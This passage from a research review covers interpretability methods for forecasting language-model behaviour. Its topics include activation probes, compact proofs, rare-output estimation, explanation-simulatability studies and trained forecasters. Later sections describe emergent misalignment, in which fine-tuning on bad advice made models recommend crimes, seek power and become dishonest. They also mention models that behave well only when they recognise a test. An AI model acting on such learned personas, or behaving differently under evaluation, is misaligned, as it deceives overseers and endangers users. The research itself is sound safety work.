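Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. They used five tasks and changed the prompts in ten ways, such as translating them or adding typos. Half the answers in each test were wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. On familiar price questions, a probe on the last token scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.627, about the same as the model's confidence, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.856. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' average.

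Counterfactual simulation had a smaller advantage where researchers knew less about the mechanism. MMLU's multiple-choice questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law and have little in common except their format. When a distracting passage was added to the questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 and the model's confidence scored 0.770, but confidence did better on the unaltered questions.

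The method also requires running the model on each new prompt, so it can flag doubtful answers but can't forecast behaviour on prompts nobody has seen. Li and colleagues made their forecasts without running the models on any new strings.

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to much harder problems, for which nobody has an algorithm to start from. Entrants in this competition have to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. In the organisers' first trials with an 8-billion-weight model, a probe was right about 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10 percentage points, so these results are weak.

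### Whether a useful pattern has to be a cause

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. The question-forming models are a counterexample, at least to the general claim, because their attention heads helped to predict which rule a model would use even though ablating them made almost no difference.

But Li and colleagues compare many models, while Huang and colleagues compare different prompts to the same model. If the training runs that produce a rule also tend to produce a certain head, the head is a useful marker of the rule across models, regardless of what the head does. A signal that accompanies a model's correct answers to questions about dollars may have nothing to do with how the model compares numbers, so it can easily disappear when the currency changes. Evidence that the model uses a feature is a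 reason to expect the feature to remain informative.

Markers can also fail when developers change how they train models. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 in the bracket experiment suggests that even modest changes to the training settings weaken markers somewhat.

The causal tests also differ in how specific they are. Making all attention uniform shows whether a model depends on its attention patterns, but not what information they carry. Huang and colleagues ran a more specific test, in which they copied one intermediate result and predicted a particular change in the answer. Even so, they found that some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right. The model probably computes these representations easily whether or not it answers correctly, and any error happens later.

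Both studies therefore show that faithfulness, the match between an explanation and the process behind the behaviour, is different from predictive value. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and warns that causal findings often do not hold when the data change. In one case it cites, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Developers who want to forecast behaviour from a feature should test those forecasts on data unlike the data used to find it, even if ablation has already shown that the feature affects behaviour.

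### An error predicted from a mechanism

Knowledge of a mechanism can also suggest where a model will fail. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. This is difficult because the model receives tokens rather than characters. It has to add up the lengths of the tokens in the current line, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

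The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve in its activations. Moving the activations to a different point on the curve changed where the model broke the line. A simple probe had predicted the count very accurately without revealing the curve. The researchers had started with only probes and interventions, and made little progress until sparse features showed them what to look for.

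Certain attention heads find the start of the line by attending to the previous line break. When the team examined these heads on a wider range of text, some of them attended to "@@" instead. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" separates sections, so it can make sense to restart the count there. The team reasoned that "@@" would also draw the heads' attention away from the line break in ordinary prose.

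Researchers tested the effect of inserting "@@" into a passage about chemical elements. Before the insertion, the model gave a line break a probability of 79%, as the next word, "aluminum", would not fit on the line. When they inserted "@@" without changing the line's length, the attention heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They then tried 180 other two-character insertions. Most reduced the probability only moderately, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few, mostly sequences that also occur in code, had a large effect. Insertions that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to reduce the probability more.

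This is closer to what Olah hoped for than a correlation across many models, because researchers used the mechanism to find a specific, unusual input and correctly predict the kind of error it would cause. The control shows that brute force could also have found the input, since testing a couple of hundred pairs of characters takes little compute, but someone would first have had to suspect that stray symbols affect line breaks. The example is also favourable, because the team deliberately chose a task that the model performs well, since such tasks tend to have clearer mechanisms. The analysis took a lot of researchers' time.

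### Turning an explanation into a proof

A forecast of a single error says nothing about how often a model will fail overall. In 2024, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), used an understanding of small models' mechanisms to prove a minimum accuracy for them. Such a proof establishes that

average accuracy over all specified inputs ≥ b

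for some number b. The obvious proof is to run the model on every input, which is possible only for tiny problems. An explanation of how the model works can make the proof shorter, because many inputs no longer need separate checks.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. If the input is 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention, and a model can still output 41.

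Checking all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs gave the exact average accuracy, 99.92%. A shorter proof used the structure of the models to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. If a model is right on all the relevant inputs of this kind, it must also be right on the more varied ones. This proof took about 4 million times less computation and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that used more of the explanation reduced the computation by about another factor of 16, but the best of them guaranteed only 70.2%.

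The guarantee weakens because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. A harmful component can't be treated as noise, so a merely correlated pattern doesn't help in this setting. When a model's attention matched the simple explanation more closely, proofs of the same length usually guaranteed a higher minimum. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, since a simpler and more accurate explanation should allow a tighter or shorter proof.

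Assuming the worst case also makes the method hard to scale. Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices that the model multiplies together, leaving a small error in each. In the model itself, these errors mostly did not build up, but the team had no short explanation of why. The proof therefore had to allow for the worst combination of errors, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the guarantee useless. The models in this study had only one layer and no MLP blocks, whereas a large language model has far more components whose errors could combine. The proof also covers only the specified inputs.

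### Estimating the probability of very rare outputs

Researchers can estimate how likely a behaviour is without assuming the worst case. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a small transformer would produce a particular token on inputs drawn from a specified random source. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the token. They found the true values by running the model about 4 billion times.

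One approach, importance sampling, deliberately generates inputs that are more likely to produce the token and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) is its probability under the new source, then

P(token) = average over x from q of [p(x)/q(x) × I(x)],

where I(x) is 1 if the model produces the token and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 1% of the new inputs produce the token, and each of those was a million times less likely under the original source. The estimate is then 0.01 × 0.000001, or 1 in 100 million.

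The other approach extrapolates from activations. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's final activation for each of n inputs and split it into a part along a direction that favours the rare token and a part containing everything else. If the two parts are independent, pairing every first part with every second part turns n real activations into n² artificial ones. About 65,000 runs then yield some 4 billion combinations, and the token's estimated probability is the share of them that would produce it.

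Importance sampling performed best, but it requires finding an input that causes the behaviour, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function for which nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of any particular output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A model that misbehaves only on a cue nobody can find would pose the same problem, which is the main reason to keep working on methods that use activations.

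Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to how Wu and Hilton compared the methods. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero, for which the scoring formula is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that can handle zeros and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

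They also introduce a new estimator, which breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps. If s measures how close an activation is to producing the token, and L₁, L₂ and so on are increasingly high levels of s, with the token appearing at the last level, then

P(token) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂) × …

Eight steps with a probability of 10% each multiply to a probability of 1 in 100 million. At each step, the method keeps the activations that have reached the new level and generates variations of them. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it performed better than Wu and Hilton's activation method on the one- and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method could perform better because it tends to estimate too high. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might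 reasonably prefer overestimates. Both methods depend on assumptions about how activations vary, and the new one can be biased if the distribution it fits to the activations is wrong.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running inputs through it. The method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how the averages, correlations and departures from a bell curve change from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. But these networks had random weights, and training creates structure that could make such approximations fail.

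All of these estimates require a precise description of the inputs, which nobody has for a chatbot's future conversations. For a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might receive in use. An estimator could then test for any chance of catastrophic behaviour, provided catastrophe is defined strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident. Experiments on language models have so far estimated the probability of a single token, but a catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions.

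## Whether explanations help forecast a language model's answers

A transparency tool usually produces an explanation, such as a list of features or a paragraph about an activation. A person or an AI agent then has to turn it into a forecast. To test whether the explanation helps, researchers can ask an observer to predict the model's behaviour with and without it.

Suppose a model receives an input x and gives the answer y. Somebody alters the input to x′, and an observer P predicts the model's answer to x′. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the observer's two attempts as

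without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation e: P(x, y, e, x′).

An explanation has predictive value if observers predict the model's answers more accurately with it than without it. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability, because the observer simulates the model on an input it did not receive. (Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation is a different method that copies activations between prompts and needs no observer.) The predictions made without the explanation are needed for comparison because observers can often guess the answer anyway. For example, anyone who has seen a model say that eagles can fly will expect it to say the same of sparrows.

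### Tests with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), when researchers mostly judged interpretability by whether it looked right. They argued that explanations are needed for safety because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. In their forward simulation test, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In their counterfactual test, the person also sees the output and says how the input would have to change to produce a different one. Later researchers mostly change the input themselves and ask the person to predict the new output, which is easier to score.

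People can do well on such tests without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to prevent this. An explanation of an answer often gives the answer away, so they showed participants explanations for some examples and tested them on others. They also balanced the cases the model got right against those it got wrong, so that participants couldn't succeed just by knowing the correct answers. Thirty-two students made over 2,100 predictions about models that either classified film reviews as positive or negative or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

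Without explanations, the students predicted the models correctly 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points. Another method, which compares an input with a similar known case, raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points. The other three methods had no clear effect. Only two of the 20 comparisons were significant, so one of those results could easily be due to chance. But most estimates had a margin of error of around ten points, so the study could also have missed modest benefits. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

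Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,150 people. Participants studied pictures and an image classifier's answers, and some also saw heat maps showing which parts of each picture had influenced the answer. They then predicted the classifier's answers to new pictures without heat maps. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In the last round of that test, the best heat maps raised participants' accuracy from 63% to 84%. For two kinds of leaves that laypeople struggle to tell apart, the best heat maps raised it from 79% to 86%.

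No method helped with a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. This scenario, understanding a good model's failures, is the closest of the three to a safety problem. Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps show which parts of an image the classifier uses but not which features it detects there. Knowing that the ears matter helps little if the two species' ears look much alike. Consistent with this, heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes were more similar.

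They also compared usefulness with a standard measure of faithfulness: how quickly the classifier's confidence drops when the pixels a heat map marks as important are removed. More faithful heat maps were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that each need their own test.

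### Explanations in a model's own words

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary English. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can rely on these explanations. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can, a reader will infer that the model would also answer that penguins can fly. The explanation's precision is the share of such inferences that match the model's actual answers.

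GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and don't eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly would not be hard to find. On yes-or-no questions, the average precision for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 80%, compared with 50% for coin flips. Whether the models wrote the explanation before or after the answer made no clear difference. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02), so training models to give explanations that people like may not make them more predictive.

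The 80% figure does not show how much the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would have done without them. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human observers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and used it in place of people for one of their two tasks. The studies below all use AI observers, which make very large tests affordable. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that an AI observer can bypass the explanation and predict the answer from other information.

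### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used this test on three of the tools that read activations. They first needed many natural behaviours with known causes. Earlier studies had mostly planted a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion on a multiple-choice question, and checked whether the answer changed when the hint was removed. Karvonen and colleagues instead built an automatic pipeline to find odd behaviour in ordinary use and identify its cause.

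The pipeline takes prompts mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question to test whether a response shows the behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, samples 30 new responses each time and measures how the behaviour's frequency changes. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's conclusion. Each investigation costs about $2.

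In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

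Other edits narrowed down the cause. The error rate was 57% with the names "upper" and "lower" and 20% with "range" and "offset". Removing the rest of the program made little difference. The error rate was still 73% when a comment explained what each parameter did. Gemma apparently relied on the usual meanings of the names even after working through the arithmetic correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. Leaving this gap is sensible because chance can easily move a rate based on 30 responses by ten points. The false claims are not obviously false, since each comes from a hypothesis the agent chose to test. After removing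 vague mechanisms, results that didn't reproduce and edits that changed several things at once, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

A second AI agent, the predictor, read a conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table shows how often each version of the predictor gave a true claim about Gemma a higher probability than a false one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

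| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, and for the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims about Gemma. Allowing more tool calls did not help. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

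### Why the tools did not help

The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". This raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63%.

The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes gave the predictor useful insight. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to assess the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the reminder would make no difference.

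In another case the tool misled the predictor. A user asked about the goals of streamers on the video platform Twitch without naming anyone, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for being famous. Gemma had actually copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, which had been the predictor's first guess before it used the tool.

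The autoencoder's descriptions generally mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictor's estimates improved its score by only 0.001. Most of what they suggested was already apparent from the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would need to examine weights or circuits. Current tools may also fail to extract information that is there, and training them on data like the study's might help. Or the predictors may need better instructions. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find behaviours that researchers implanted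 by narrow fine-tuning, perhaps because the implanted behaviour shows up as something unrelated to the prompt.

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment that determines the right answer, and ablation or steering would come close to that. This rule makes the test fair, but it excludes the methods that give the best evidence about causes. It also leaves the best possible score unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. If that score were only slightly above 0.81, even an excellent tool would appear useless.

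The test also covers only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain. Anyone with access to the model could run that edit, so nobody needs a tool for these cases. Tools are most valuable when no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it was aware, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because a capable reader of the conversation has the greatest advantage, and a tool has the least to add, when the cause is in the visible prompt.

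Defenders of these tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included translated prompts with untranslated answers. They described each behaviour to two Claude models trained before the cases became public and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and might have hinted at them, but the result suggests that the right hypothesis is often not hard to think of.

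### Asking the model to explain itself

Models' own explanations have been more useful for prediction in a more structured setting. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and to explain them. For each case, the researchers found another in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Five other AI models then predicted each model's judgement on the second case, with and without its explanation of the first.

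Let A₀ be the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has delivered 30% of it. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations improved accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The benefit was greatest for judgements about diabetes (43%) and smallest for moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car (6%).

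Predictions could still have been much better. For Qwen3-32B, predictions made with its explanations achieved 36% of the possible improvement, while a perfect predictor could have achieved 78%. Some errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues caution that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning, and that explanations that help on average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

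Karvonen and colleagues also tested self-explanations on two Qwen models and found that they helped none of five predictors. After they trained the models to write explanations like those from the pipeline, weak predictors improved but strong ones got worse, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. They suggest that the tasks may explain the difference from Mayne's result. A patient's record contains about ten features, and an explanation of which ones mattered is useful. The cause of an odd mistake in a long conversation could be almost anything, and the model's explanation may not include it. When Qwen3-8B picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows, it gave the show's popularity as a reason. But it picked the show in all 30 responses when the show was listed first, and in only 4 of 30 when the show was listed last.

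### Whether models have private knowledge of themselves

A self-explanation might help because it draws on information about the model that an outside observer can't get, but any sensible explanation of the answer might help just as much. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on the same measure.

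However, most of the benefit remained when other models' explanations replaced a model's own. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations delivered 35.9% of the possible improvement, and other models' explanations delivered 31.7%. Part of the advantage of a model's own explanations could come from the hidden reasoning that some models write before answering and can consult when explaining themselves. That can't account for the advantage in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write hidden reasoning, although their advantage was the smallest.

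Karvonen and colleagues looked for private knowledge in another way and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits. Each model was trained on about 24,000 claims about itself and, separately, on about 24,000 claims about the other. A model with private knowledge should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training, but neither did. Earlier experiments with planted hints had given mixed results, and one found that the same two models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think such effects may be fragile, or may need more training to appear when the behaviours are so varied. The evidence so far supports a small advantage in simple judgements but none in explaining unexpected behaviour.

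### Forecasters that give no explanation

The training did teach Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) do without explanations altogether. They train a separate model, called a behaviour forecaster, to read one prompt, the target model's written reasoning and its answer, and to output only numbers.

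The forecaster starts as a copy of the target model and learns one of two tasks. One is to forecast whether the target would give the same answer again. If c of n runs gave a certain answer, the correct forecast for a run with that answer is

(c − 1) / (n − 1),

so an answer that appears in 8 of 10 runs scores 7/9, or 0.78. The other task is to forecast how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt. If r is the share of runs that give the answer and r′ is the share after removing one part, the dependence is

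(r − r′) / r,

with negative values counted as zero. A fall from 90% to 45% gives 0.5. Levy and colleagues obtained the training data by running the target about ten times on every version of every prompt. This is expensive, but each forecast afterwards takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that a leading model needs to read the same material.

The forecasters were compared with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning but had no special training. The prompts were factual claims, logic puzzles and, for OLMo only, mathematical word problems. The table shows the correlation between the order of the forecasts and the order of the true values, where 1 is a perfect match.

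| Target model and forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, dependence on each part of the prompt | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, same answer again | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, dependence on each part of the prompt | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, same answer again | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |

The trained forecasters had the best average in every row, but results varied widely by type of question. In forecasting whether OLMo would repeat an answer, Claude did slightly better than the trained forecaster on factual claims (0.607 against 0.580). Most of the forecaster's advantage came from logic puzzles, where it scored 0.627 against Claude's 0.069.

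Levy and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning contains information that ordinary reading misses. The results support this for repeated answers, because removing the reasoning from the forecaster's input cut its score from 0.568 to 0.316. For dependence on the prompt, the reasoning contributed almost nothing, since removing it lowered the score only from 0.723 to 0.714. Without training, OLMo did much worse than either outside model at making the same forecasts from its own reasoning. This gives no evidence of self-knowledge, but OLMo is also far less capable at reading text than the outside models.

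### Whether a forecast needs an explanation

Levy and colleagues argue that trust in an AI system depends on being able to forecast its behaviour, and that explanations are one way to do this. If so, a forecaster that sends unstable answers to a person for review serves much of the purpose of transparency, even if nobody understands how the forecaster works. Such a forecaster may work even where explanations are hardest to give. Karvonen and colleagues filtered the claims with the vaguest mechanisms out of their main test. On those claims, their trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.822.

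A forecaster learns to answer only the question it was trained on. Levy and colleagues could train theirs because they could run the target model repeatedly and count its answers. Nobody can collect such data for a failure that no one has thought of, or for one too dangerous to cause on purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally wanted explanations for this reason, and Olah's problem of unknown failures is the same.

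An explanation can suggest new questions. Someone who learns that the names "max" and "min" misled Gemma can guess that "upper" and "lower" will too, and can look for other functions with misleading names. This helps because a forecaster can estimate the effect of renaming the parameters only after somebody has thought of renaming them.

A forecaster is also a neural network, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Levy and colleagues trained one on factual claims and mathematics, then tested it on logic puzzles, where its forecasts of repeated answers were no better than random (0.005). Brief training on the puzzles raised the score to 0.438. Without measured outcomes for the puzzles, a user could not have known that the first forecasts were worthless. Readable explanations can fail just as badly, and Qwen's confident explanations did mislead predictors, but they at least contain claims that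 someone can check. For about $2, a developer can edit the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

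## Forecasting how further training will change a model

The forecasts so far concern a model whose weights stay fixed. But developers keep training their models, so they also need to forecast how the next round will change a model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset looked ordinary, and Anthropic learned only after release that it had made the model more dishonest. A forecast made before training would have let the company change the data first.

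### Characters learned in pretraining

Emergent misalignment is the hardest case to forecast, because the obvious description of the training ("writes insecure code") has so little in common with the result ("wants to enslave humans"). In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for a better description of the training. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code and on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every dataset caused broad misalignment, but the matching datasets of correct answers did not.

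They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen after fine-tuning, steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding one of these features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

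The strongest of the ten, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to role-play prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. In the study, the toxic persona feature's activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Training it on bad car advice strengthens the features of a character who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more likely. That character also recommends crimes and wants power. Reinforcement learning experiments provide some support for this explanation. Rewarding wrong answers made models broadly misaligned, even though the models received only a score for each answer,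 which carries much less information than a written example. One of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

Later work supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web text about villains and domination. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for personality traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that while bad features strengthen, others weaken, and that reactivating some of the weakened features can realign the model.

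All of this explains a change that has already happened. Wang and colleagues came closer to a forecast when they mixed correct and incorrect training examples. The toxic persona feature rose substantially with only 5% incorrect examples, when their tests still showed no misalignment. Misalignment appeared in the tests at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore gave an earlier warning than the tests, but they still had to train the model first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew the behaviour and had questions that elicited it.

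### Why training favours the broad solution

A model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally would also fit the training data, and the persona account doesn't explain why training so rarely produces one. Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated this in 2026. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment by measures of efficiency and stability. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution consistently reaches a lower loss (training error). This makes some intuitive sense, because a model that misbehaves only on medical questions has to learn both the bad behaviour and when not to show it.

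Zhang and colleagues looked for a way around this. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the weight adjustments changed during training. They then looked for models that fitted the data at least as well as the others but behaved better elsewhere. The differences were small, and shrank as they asked the models more questions.

A forecaster may have thought of several rules that fit the data, such as getting the coin and running to the far right. If training generally favours the easier solution, the forecaster could measure which rule is easiest to learn and predict that the model will learn it.

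### Scoring a dataset with a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a named trait, such as evil. To compute it, researchers have the model answer the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be kind. They average the activations at one layer over each set of answers and subtract:

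v = h(evil) − h(kind).

They can then score a training dataset before using it. Let h(data) be the average activation when the unmodified model reads the answers in the dataset, and h(own) the average for the model's own answers to the same prompts. The score is the difference between them, measured along v:

s = (h(data) − h(own)) · v / ‖v‖.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. If the evil answers average (4, 1) and the kind ones average (1, 5), then v is the difference, (3, −4), which has length 5. If the model's own answers average (2, 3) and the answers in a dataset average (3, 2), the dataset differs from the model by (1, −1) and its score is (3 + 4)/5, or 1.4. A second dataset that averages (3, 4) differs from the model's own answers by just as much, but its score is (3 − 4)/5, or −0.2. The forecast is that the first dataset will make the model more evil and the second will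 not. Predicting the rate of bad answers from a score of 1.4 requires results from earlier training runs.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predict and control the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. Scoring training data with these vectors also takes little compute, since the model only has to process the data and write its own answers. But someone has to name a trait before computing a vector for it. For example, OpenAI had no reason to compute a vector for mentioning goblins before it trained GPT-5.1, though it could have done so.

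### Whether one direction fits every dataset

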